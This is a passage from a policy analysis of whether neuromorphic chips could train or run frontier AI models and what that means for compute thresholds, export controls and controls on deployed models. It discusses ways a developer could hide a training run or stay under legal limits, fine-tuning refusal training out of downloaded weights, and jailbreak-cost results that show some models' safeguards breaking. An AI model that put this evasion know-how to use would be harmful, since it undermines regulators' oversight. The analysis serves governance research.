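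This precedent shows that a company can turn an inference design into a training design within a few years. It applies best to NorthPole, which runs conventional networks on digital circuits. A training version would mainly require engineering work, although adding attached memory would remove much of what distinguishes NorthPole from other accelerators.

For chips that would learn by local rules, the analogy fails in the most important respect, because Google already had a learning method that worked. The models on the first TPU had been trained by backpropagation on other machines, and the backward pass consists largely of matrix multiplications, the operation the chip was built for. The engineers therefore knew which calculation the later training chip had to perform and that this calculation would work. A designer of a spiking chip with local learning lacks that assurance, even with more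 memory and faster links, because no strictly local rule has matched backpropagation at large scale.

### Amazon: training cores inside inference chips

Amazon also built a chip for inference, Inferentia, before building one for training, Trainium. According to CloudOptimo's *Amazon's Custom ML Accelerators*, Trainium has newer cores that support 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers and stochastic rounding. Low-precision neuromorphic chips would need much the same additions.

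Amazon then used the training core for inference as well. AWS's *Neuron Hardware* lists one core design for the first Inferentia and a second that Trainium and Inferentia2 share. Training and inference chips can therefore differ more in the memory, links and software around the core than in the core itself. The same core suits both tasks because both use the same dense arithmetic. Using a spiking core for both brings less benefit, because the error signals in training are less sparse than spikes.

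Google has recently gone back to separate chips. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* presents TPU 8t for large-scale pretraining and TPU 8i for inference and reinforcement learning, both announced in 2026. Grouping reinforcement learning with inference is consistent with the measured shares. The two chips still come from one family and run the same software, so dividing a run between them is much easier than dividing it between GPUs and a neuromorphic system.

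### IBM: two generations without on-chip learning

By contrast, IBM didn't add learning when it redesigned its neuromorphic chip. TrueNorth, from 2014, was a spiking chip with a million neurons that ran networks engineers had trained elsewhere. Its 2023 successor, NorthPole, replaced spikes with conventional low-precision arithmetic, which made it better at running models trained on GPUs.

IBM had nearly a decade between the chips, and in that time Google showed the commercial value of a training chip. IBM apparently still judged that keeping all the weights on the chip for inference was more valuable than being able to train. One company's choices don't prove that neuromorphic training is impossible.

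IBM's analogue work is divided in the same way. IBM Research describes inference as the goal of an accelerator that combines analogue memory with digital processors. To make the weights accurate enough, the accelerator relies on hardware-aware training, in which a conventional computer trains the network while simulating the chip's imperfections. IBM's newest algorithms for training in analogue memory, described earlier, update the weights there without help from a digital processor. The group behind them plans to train small models on real devices, but IBM Research says this depends on suitable analogue hardware becoming available.

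### What other developers plan

Intel's hopes for Hala Point concern adapting a model after pretraining, but Intel has given no date or model size. Béna and colleagues' proposal for SpiNNaker 2, which SpiNNcloud sells, also concerns adapting a model after pretraining.

Unconventional AI has much more money for a new design than most academic projects. The Next Web reports that the startup raised \$475 million in its first funding round, in December 2025, at a valuation of \$4.5 billion. Its founder, Naveen Rao, previously founded Nervana, an AI chip company that Intel bought. *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025), an interview published by one of the startup's investors, discusses replacing digital computers with analogue ones for AI. The company has announced plans to publish the design of a physical chip, build a complete set of hardware and software for inference, and sell computing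 as a service. These plans do not include training on the chip.

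## Laws and policy: what depends on where training happens

Governments base much of their frontier AI policy on the computing power that training needs. Some laws apply based on the number of operations in a training run, whatever machine performs them. Others restrict sales of particular chips, so they might not cover a new kind of chip.

### Why computing power became a handle

The original statement of the case is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues. They name four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models:

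- **Detectability.** Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that draw a lot of power.
- **Excludability.** Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them.
- **Quantifiability.** Developers can measure and report how much computing they use, and others can check it.
- **Concentrated supply.** A few companies dominate chip design, chip production and the lithography machines that production requires.

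These properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence who can develop it. Neuromorphic chips that could train frontier models would affect some of these properties more than others.

Moving a training run to today's neuromorphic hardware would do little to hide its power use. In the most favourable calculation for Intel's Hala Point, a 90-day run of $10^{26}$ operations draws 1.7 megawatts. For the same run, NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs would draw about 1.8 megawatts at their peak rate, including everything else on the site. On dense work the Hala Point machines would draw about 44 megawatts, which would make them easier to find than the GPUs. Only a much better chip would make the run much harder to detect. One ten times as efficient as a Rubin site would need less than 200 kilowatts, too little to stand out.

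The amount of computation would be harder to check, because a chip that skips inactive neurons has no single obvious operation count. Concentrated supply is probably the property most at risk, because excludability depends on who makes the chips. NorthPole, for example, is made on an older 12-nanometre process. If such a chip could train frontier models, more factories could make it, and more governments would have to cooperate to withhold it.

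### Laws that count operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. The EU amended the Act in May 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

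The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. A developer can use the hardware, with the formula

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the running time, $H$ each chip's peak speed and $U$ the average share of that peak achieved. The European Commission applies this to "GPUs or other hardware units", so neuromorphic machines are not exempt. A developer can also count from the model's design, which for many dense language models means the familiar $6ND$. Either way, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. For Hala Point, the stated peak is about 26 times the highest rate it could reach on dense work, so a developer would have to measure $U$ carefully.

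California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". That wording fits neuromorphic chips better than the EU's does, since many of these chips use integers or spikes. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses $10^{26}$ operations. The version the legislature first passed also required more than $100 million in computing costs, so cheaper hardware could have taken a model below that limit without reducing the number of operations. Later amendments replaced the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue. California's heavier duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that crossed $10^{26}$ on cheap chips would have fewer obligations than a large one.

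*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that thresholds of this kind are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems because such systems complete tasks with very few floating-point operations. One of its examples is NorthPole's efficiency at running a language model. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and NorthPole wasn't used to train that model.

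Their argument is stronger for very sparse networks. If a language model as sparse as Intel's test network for Hala Point could match a dense one trained with $10^{26}$ operations, its training might count as only $10^{24}$, below every threshold. Current evidence is against this. The spiking models in the scaling study by Saunders and colleagues would need roughly five times as many operations as a Transformer to reach the same loss, even with the largest saving their sparsity would allow.

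The EU, California and New York thresholds would therefore still cover most frontier models trained on neuromorphic chips, but regulators might not find out about those models. The European Commission depends largely on developers' own estimates and notifications. It can also demand information, evaluate models, designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than the operation count, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work reasonably well against a company that sells its model in Europe, because the model is public, but they do little against a developer who keeps the model secret. Chip sales and large data centres currently give outsiders another way to discover such a developer. If neuromorphic training removed those clues, the laws would still apply but would be much harder to enforce.

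Learning after release is unlikely to trigger new obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines generally make a company that modifies someone else's model responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, one Hala Point system would need about 1,400 years of dense computation to reach that threshold.

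### Rules that describe chips

US export rules restrict hardware whether the buyer wants to train models or run them. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justified the rules by citing China's use of advanced chips in both "the development and deployment" of AI models with military value.

The main entry on the US control list, 3A090, gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP):

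$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

The export rules' performance score counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and a chip that can skip zeros is scored as if it did not. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists score thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. A score of 4,800 alone makes a chip subject to export controls. Between 1,600 and 4,800, whether a chip is controlled also depends on its performance density, which is the score divided by its area in square millimetres.

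| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |
| B200 GPU | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| NorthPole | 400 | 4 | About 1,600 |
| Loihi 2, at Hala Point's stated peak | 17 | 8 | About 140 |
| Loihi 2, dense work | 0.7 at most | 8 | About 5 |

The entry's notes explicitly include neural processors and in-memory processors, so a brain-like design doesn't exempt a chip. Loihi 2 falls outside the entry because it is too slow. NorthPole's score is right at the lowest limit, but the chip measures about 800 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2. The entry covers a chip with that score only if its density is at least 3.2, so NorthPole probably falls outside too.

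Putting many such chips in one machine doesn't bring them under this entry. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* has a matching entry for computers, 4A090, which covers digital, hybrid and analogue machines only if they contain at least one chip that meets the limits by itself. None of Hala Point's 1,152 chips does. An older entry, 4A003, adds up the speed of a whole computer, but it counts only arithmetic on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, so a Loihi 2 machine would score zero.

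Entry 4A004, which is obscure, fits neuromorphic chips much better. It controls "neural computers", defined by the hardware's ability to change the weights and number of its connections "based on previous data", and sets no minimum speed. Loihi 2 appears to meet at least the part about weights, since its cores can change them during use. A chip with permanently fixed weights would not qualify, and NorthPole probably wouldn't either, because it receives its weights from outside. Control lists in other countries use the same definition. Export law therefore already has a category for hardware that learns, but whether a particular chip belongs in it would depend on how officials read the definition.

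Other rules depend on who designs the chip. US rules presume that certain advanced chips from designers without approval fall under 3A090 unless the factory or packaging company shows otherwise. It can do so by attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027. Loihi 2 has about 2.3 billion and NorthPole 22 billion, so chips of this size could pass, but a wafer-sized processor might not. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

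The same rule closed a gap in the older controls, which covered shipments of chips but not their use from abroad. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million across a data centre or a group of linked ones.

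That equals about 86 Rubin GPUs or 333 B200s. Running at peak rate for 90 days, either group could perform $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, slightly more than the EU's threshold. The rule therefore adds chips together, which the older chip entries do not. But according to Morrison Foerster, it covers only chips and computers under entries 3A090 and 4A090, and related items. So a data centre could rent out any number of Loihi 2 chips without reaching the limit.

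| Rule | What it depends on | Would it cover training on neuromorphic chips? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations: more than $10^{25}$ | Yes, though a very sparse model could count as less |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Operations: more than $10^{26}$, with heavier duties for developers with high revenue | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Entries 3A090 and 4A090 | Chip: speed and density of each one | Only if a single chip is powerful enough |
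| Entry 4A003 | Computer: combined 64-bit speed | No, for chips without 64-bit arithmetic |
| Entry 4A004 | Chip: hardware that changes its own weights | Probably, if the chip itself learns |
| Presumption about advanced chips | Supplier: the designer's approval and location, with a transistor count as one defence | Depends on the designer and the size of the chip |
| Rule of 19 November 2026 | Chip and customer: controlled hardware, location of the customer's headquarters | Only if another entry already controls the chips |

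The November rule also removed most of BIS's January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, which BIS had not been enforcing. Under that rule, cloud companies were supposed to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted help training a model whose weights the rule controlled. The November rule's requirements depend on who uses the chips and how many there are, not on whether they are used for training or inference.

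### Could someone hide a frontier training run?

Neuromorphic hardware would seriously undermine governance of training runs if four premises were true together:

1. Neuromorphic chips can pretrain a model at frontier scale.
2. A developer can obtain them outside the controlled supply of AI chips.
3. A cluster of them would go unnoticed.
4. The developer can afford it.

The weakest premise is that neuromorphic hardware could pretrain models at frontier scale. The networks trained on neuromorphic chips so far are tiny, no strictly local learning rule has matched backpropagation at large scale, and spiking models need more compute than Transformers. An inference chip like NorthPole could be developed into a training chip, as Google did with its own inference chip, but the result would probably be close to a conventional accelerator.

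**Obtaining the chips** is partly plausible. Most current designs fall below the limits in entry 3A090, and a future training chip could be designed to stay below them too. A chip with a score just under 1,600 could perform nearly 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Completing $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days would take about 64,000 of these chips running at peak, compared with 735 Rubin GPUs. Connecting so many weak chips would be difficult, but neuromorphic designers aim to keep weights local and send few messages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a general weakness in export controls, which rely on governments being able to stop buyers from combining lower-performance chips but give them no way to do it.

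Too few neuromorphic chips are currently available to buy for the example run. SpiNNaker 2's makers have produced about 35,000 chips, whereas the run would take at least 740,000 Loihi 2 chips. The factory's operator would notice an order of that size, and the government that regulates the factory might too. A state with its own factories could avoid this problem, but it could also make GPUs. The SpikingBrain team trained on Chinese GPUs, which required no new learning method.

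Other ways around the controls are also easier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to substantial evidence of smuggling and warns that additional controls would give rival countries more reason to build their own computing industry. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse exports of NVIDIA's H200 and less advanced chips to China, and it now reviews applications case by case. Anyone who can get GPUs legally or from smugglers has little reason to try an unproven kind of chip. But the incentive to build a domestic industry matters in the long run, because a country cut off from GPUs might fund neuromorphic training even if the early results were poor.

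A training run of $10^{26}$ operations on neuromorphic hardware could **go unnoticed**, because drawing a few megawatts would not identify a site as an AI data centre. A run on the newest GPUs would be nearly as easy to hide. Neuromorphic hardware would add a new danger only if it were much more efficient than GPUs at training, and measurements so far don't show this.

**Affordability** has the least evidence, because Intel doesn't publish a price for Loihi 2. At an assumed $20,000 per wafer, the silicon would cost about $6.5 million in the best case and about $170 million for dense work. Neither figure includes designing a chip that can train, faulty chips, packaging or the links between chips. Li and colleagues give a rental price of $2 an hour for an NVIDIA H800. At that price, $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $70 million if the H800s ran at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate. Neuromorphic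 hardware could be cheaper only if a very sparse language model learned as well as a dense one, so this premise has the same problem as the first.

A chip with enough memory, precision and speed to pretrain well is more likely to exceed export limits. Spreading the same computing power across more, weaker chips avoids those limits but makes the cluster larger and increases the traffic between chips.

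Critics of the threat argument can also argue that a frontier cluster would remain large and costly even if neuromorphic chips worked, because leading developers would use them too and spend the savings on bigger models. By Epoch AI's estimate, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would offset less than a year and a half of growth. After that, a hidden cluster the size of today's would fall behind the frontier again.

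This is a good objection to the claim that anyone could secretly lead the field. It is less reassuring about safety, because a dangerous model stays dangerous when a better one appears. If $10^{26}$ operations are enough to train a dangerous model, more people will be able to afford to train one each year as training gets cheaper. Improvements in GPUs and training methods are already making training cheaper, so neuromorphic hardware might add to an existing problem, but on current evidence only slightly.

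### When GPUs train and other chips generate

It is much more plausible that neuromorphic chips will only generate rollouts or synthetic data for training on GPUs than that they will do the training themselves. Generation accounts for about 80% of the operations in some reinforcement learning runs, so it matters how the law treats it.

EU law appears to count nearly all of this computation. When developers check whether a model has crossed $10^{25}$ operations, the European Commission tells them to include the computation that generates synthetic data, unless the data are public. Discarded samples count too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission's guidelines don't name rollouts, but a rollout is also generated text that the model learns from, and the general rule covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The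 type of chip makes no difference, so moving four-fifths of a run's operations to neuromorphic hardware would not lower its total.

SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. It is less clear whether the law counts compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic data separately.

Under the EU's exceptions, developers can leave out of the total the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, train a reward model, or train a teacher model for distillation. If they start from existing weights, however, they must include the earlier training. The spiking model SpikingBrain-7B began with the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, so its total includes the $7.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations that trained the original. BiSpikCLM, another spiking model, started from random weights and imitated a teacher, so the teacher's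 training doesn't count. At frontier scale, a developer could use the distillation exception to keep a model below the threshold, whether it was trained on neuromorphic chips or GPUs.

Export controls are easier to work around this way because they limit the number of controlled chips, not total computation. The GPUs allowed under the November rule can perform $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days at peak. If other hardware did 40% of the work, they could support a training run of $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and if it did 80%, a run of $5.8 \times 10^{25}$. The gain is limited because pretraining involves almost no generation and would still have to run on the GPUs.

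The same problem affects proposals for international agreements that would permit inference but restrict training, for example by having inspectors cap the computing power available for weight updates. If inference remained unlimited, a developer could generate all its rollouts and synthetic data on the machines permitted for inference and use the capped ones only for weight updates. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count rollouts and private synthetic data towards the cap, as the EU does, or limit inference as well.

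This division of work would be hard for inspectors to detect from network traffic. A model with a trillion active parameters that spends $10^{26}$ operations on generation produces about 50 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 150 TB, or about 19 megabytes per second over 90 days, which an ordinary office internet connection can carry. Splitting a model's layers between sites during pretraining would require sending far more data, so a limit on connections could prevent that but still let rollouts through. Reinforcement learning also requires sending new weights back to the generating machines, but Cursor has already reduced those transfers to a few gigabytes per update.

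A large group of tightly connected chips would also become a less reliable sign of training, since NorthPole needs 84 linked cards just to run a model with 8 billion parameters. An inspector would have to check what the chips can do and what they are running, as well as count them.

Inference-only hardware could make some agreements easier to verify. A chip with permanently fixed weights, such as Taalas's HC1, can't train its own model or load a new one. Inspectors could check the design once and then pay less attention to how the owner uses it, although the chip could still generate synthetic data for training elsewhere. Chips that learn while they run would make verification harder. Kashif and colleagues note that audits usually assume fixed weights, which an inspector can copy and examine, whereas weights on a learning chip keep changing. If such chips could ever do large-scale training,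 an agreement could no longer use the type of workload to separate permitted inference from restricted training. It would need a limit on hardware that can change its own weights, similar to the existing export entry for neural computers.

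## Laws and policy: what cheap inference changes for deployment and the spread of models

If neuromorphic chips can run AI models but not train them, rules on training runs remain mostly effective, but the chips change who can use a finished model. Most controls over use depend on the model staying on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, so they stop working once someone runs a capable model on their own hardware. GPUs already make that possible, so neuromorphic chips matter only to the extent that they make private use cheaper, more portable or harder to notice.

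### Controls over a finished model

Customers of a closed model send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and never receive the weights, so the developer can refuse a customer, change the model or take it offline. Governments can use this control too. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models around June 2026. No one could withdraw a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

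| Control | With a hosted model | With a copy on private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer can limit, change or withdraw the model | No effect |
| Usage monitoring | The developer looks for misuse and closes accounts | No effect |
| Refusal training | The model declines dangerous requests | Works until the user trains it away |
| Account checks by cloud companies | The company checks who rents its chips | No effect on someone who owns the chips |
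| Security of the weights | Keeps outsiders from copying the model | No effect once a copy is out |

A model keeps its refusal training when it runs on private hardware, because that training is part of the weights. But a user who has the weights can fine-tune them on examples of the model complying, which takes far less computation than training the model did. Taalas's HC1 chip has its weights fixed at manufacture, but it supports low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights that change the model's behavior, so an owner could probably train an adapter to remove the refusals.

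The controls on hosted models are also imperfect. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety group FAR.AI, describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In the test, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

Monitoring has a different weakness, which is that Anthropic can only see what people do with its own models. It caught a state-sponsored group that had turned Anthropic's coding tool into an autonomous attack platform. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya, discussing Anthropic's misuse reports, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

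### What attackers use now

Recent cyberattacks give the best evidence on whether attackers need cheaper hardware. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes how attackers combine security-testing software, which directs AI agents through the steps of an attack, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who provide unauthorised access to hosted models.

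The attackers therefore already have inference they can afford, and some of them get it from hosted models despite the account checks. The NCSC found that they exploit no new kinds of weakness. It says ordinary security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the agents are easy to detect because they make so much noise on a network. AI adds speed, persistence and low cost. A cheaper chip would add to these advantages, but nothing in the NCSC's account suggests that the price of hardware limits these attackers.

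How much damage open models could do also depends on how far they trail closed ones. Raschka (2026) measures this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison with its own index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyber skills on short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare models using a combination of several cyber benchmarks.

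| Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Leading open models, on average | 4 months | First months of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 | AISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart |

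In AISI's earlier internal tests, the cyber lag was 6 to 10 months, so it has probably narrowed. Most of these comparisons are with publicly available closed models, although the October one also includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. Developers may have stronger models that they have not released.

A model that is a few months behind can still be much weaker at a particular skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out in July 2026. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a joint UK and US assessment of cyber skills that month, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Benchmarks may also overstate how well open models do ordinary work. When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own office, the open ones struggled even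 with well-defined jobs such as coding.

### Openly released weights

Anyone can download an open model, so hardware is the only remaining barrier to running one, and it is a real barrier for the largest models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that the model's developer, Moonshot, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights allowed other companies to host the model on their own machines.

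Today's neuromorphic chips would raise this barrier. At the density IBM planned for a 120-billion-parameter model, Kimi K3 would need about 10,000 NorthPole cards in 47 racks, drawing around 1.1 megawatts. Five of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs have enough memory for the same weights, though a real system would need more memory for its users' caches. Including cooling and other site overhead, five GPUs would use about 12.5 kilowatts, which many houses' electricity supply could deliver. Someone who wants to run a very large open model discreetly would find it easier to buy GPUs, or to rent access from a company that hosts the model and does little to vet its customers.

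A neuromorphic chip would change this only if it stored far more weights per dollar than current designs. Lower energy use alone would not be enough, because 12.5 kilowatts is already easy to hide and cheap to supply.

### Stolen weights

Access to the weights is the main constraint on the spread of a closed model. A trillion weights at 16 bits take up 2 TB, which a connection carrying 19 MB per second could move in 29 hours. Developers can make theft much harder by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Once a thief has a copy, a few GPUs are enough to run it for a small group, and a state or criminal organisation able to rob a leading laboratory could presumably get them.

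Neuromorphic hardware might even slow the thief down. IBM spent two weeks on eight GPUs recalibrating an 8-billion-parameter model for NorthPole after rounding its weights. With a trillion active parameters, the same procedure would take about $10^{23}$ operations. The thief could skip recalibration by using more bits per weight, but that would take up more of the chips' scarce memory. If the thief shared the converted model, however, other people with the same hardware could run it without repeating the work.

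Stealing a frontier model is also less useful when open models are close behind. At present, a stolen model would put its holder perhaps three to seven months ahead of the best openly downloadable models, and further ahead if it was stolen before release.

### Small models taught from large ones

Distillation requires neither the large model's weights nor a large machine if the small model learns only from text the large one generated. The usual constraint is getting enough of that text. The large model's developer can watch for accounts that collect text in bulk, but can do little about a small model once someone has trained it.

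Training a student model takes little compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens from the teacher takes about $4.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations by the rule of 6, which one B200 GPU could complete in about three days at 40% of its peak 8-bit rate. Generating the tokens takes more compute, and a run that short would pass on only some of the teacher's abilities.

Small models already spread without special hardware. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU lagged the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Neuromorphic chips are best suited to small models, since the largest model engineers have run on NorthPole has 8 billion parameters. But the chips would mostly make it more convenient to run small models, which people can already do. Improvements in small models are the greater danger, because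 they let people do more with hardware they already own.

### How much a tenfold saving is worth

Inference is getting cheaper quickly without neuromorphic chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year. If new hardware made inference ten times cheaper in one step, that would equal

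$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 13} \approx 0.90 \text{ years, or about 11 months}$$

of the trend. The model that a criminal group could afford next November would be affordable this December. That is a meaningful acceleration, but it happens once, whereas the trend has continued for years.

A tenfold saving gains more time for abilities that models have had for longer. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A tenfold saving therefore equals about six months of cost decline at the faster rate and 18 months at the slower one.

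Other methods give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of more than 3,000 models for quality and found a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly a halving. At that rate, a tenfold saving would equal a little over three years of price decline. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu measures prices across the whole market. An attacker with one narrow task can pick the cheapest adequate model, so Roodman and Bye's faster figure is probably the better guide to misuse.

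All of this concerns a tenfold cut in cost, but neuromorphic chips are mainly expected to cut energy use. A B200 with its share of the server draws about 1.8 kilowatts, which costs 18 cents an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even NVIDIA's older H800 rents for about $2 an hour, and 18 cents is 9% of that. If electricity is 9% of the cost, using a tenth as much lowers the total by 8%, about as much as 12 days of the 13-fold trend. Lowering the price further would require cheaper chips, but designs that keep every weight in on-chip memory need a lot of silicon.

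### Away from data centres and networks

Even if prices fall, low energy use still matters for battery-powered devices, because a battery holds a limited amount of energy. A large laptop battery holds about 100 watt-hours. With that energy, the 370-million-parameter model on Loihi 2 could generate about 890,000 tokens over six hours, not counting its input and output layers. Similar models on NVIDIA's Jetson would generate 300,000 to 500,000. The six NorthPole servers that run an 8-billion-parameter model would drain the battery in 36 seconds.

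Today's neuromorphic chips extend the battery life of devices that run very small models, but nobody has shown the same for a model that could plan a cyberattack. If a later chip could run such a model on a few watts, the model could be used in places where no cloud company checks the customer and no network operator can cut the connection. A government would have to find the device before it could seize it.

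Among military and criminal uses, lower-power inference would help flying drones less, because their motors usually need much more power than their computers. It would matter more for stationary devices that have to last for weeks, such as sensors, or for software hidden on a small computer inside somebody else's building. Most of these need only narrow abilities, which small models on ordinary chips can already provide to some extent.

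### When more inference makes a model more capable

Cheaper inference can make a model both better and less expensive to run. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford set out the policy implications in two versions of the same argument, the first being *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). By then, developers had begun to improve models by using more computation when a model answers, as well as by training larger ones.

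A model can spend that computation on a longer chain of reasoning, or many copies can work in parallel. The benefit of copies is easiest to calculate for a task with a checkable result, such as finding a way into a computer. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 18% of the time, and at least one of a hundred will succeed 87% of the time. A tenfold cut in the cost of inference would therefore make an unreliable attacker fairly reliable on the same budget. The gain is smaller when copies of one model keep making the same mistake or when the user can't tell which answer is right, and there is no gain if the model can't do the task at all.

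Laws based on training compute don't count the computation used for inference. Training takes three times as many operations per token as inference, so a model's owner would have to generate three tokens for every training token before inference took as much computation as training. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which falls below the EU's threshold, that is 45 trillion tokens. Its owner could generate that many without changing the model's legal status, unless the output went back into training. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* calls this a blind spot, since a model trained below a threshold could later gain advanced abilities from the computation used to run it.

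If strong performance requires a lot of inference, a copy of a model's weights is less useful to someone with few chips. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) therefore expects rapid growth in inference at deployment to make open-weight models, and the security of closed models' weights, somewhat less important. A chip that made inference much cheaper would make this less reassuring, because anyone with the weights could afford to run more inference. This seems a stronger reason to worry about inference-only hardware than the price of a single answer.

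Ord also distinguishes inference for customers from inference inside a developer's training programme, such as generating rollouts. The EU's training threshold appears to cover inference used in training but not inference for customers.

GPUs and similar accelerators are already expanding the supply of inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for overall computing capacity. At that pace, agent capacity grows tenfold in 18 months. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents if they run on cheap models.

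Training thresholds are still useful, because a better-trained model also gets more out of each attempt. But safety tests need to allow for inference becoming cheaper later. If costs fall 13-fold in a year, an evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do next year with $1,000 should spend about $13,000 now. If low-power hardware cut costs a further tenfold, the figure would be $130,000. A test at today's typical budget would understate the danger, and the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are public.

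### Privacy, access and defence

The properties that worry regulators are useful to most people. If a hospital runs a model on its own hardware, patient records don't have to leave the building. A lawyer or journalist who does the same can ask about confidential documents without trusting a developer's promise not to keep them. Usage monitoring catches some attackers only because the developer can read what customers write, so anyone who has privacy from the developer also escapes monitoring.

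Cheap inference could also reduce the unequal access to AI that concerns Ord. He argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that inference scaling ends the period in which nearly everyone had access to the same AI, because richer customers can pay for more computation per answer. Efficient local hardware would let more people run a good model for longer, including in places with slow or unreliable connections. Rich customers could still buy more of the same chips, so some inequality would remain.

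Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that Cisco has released open models that search code for vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers that overstated because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

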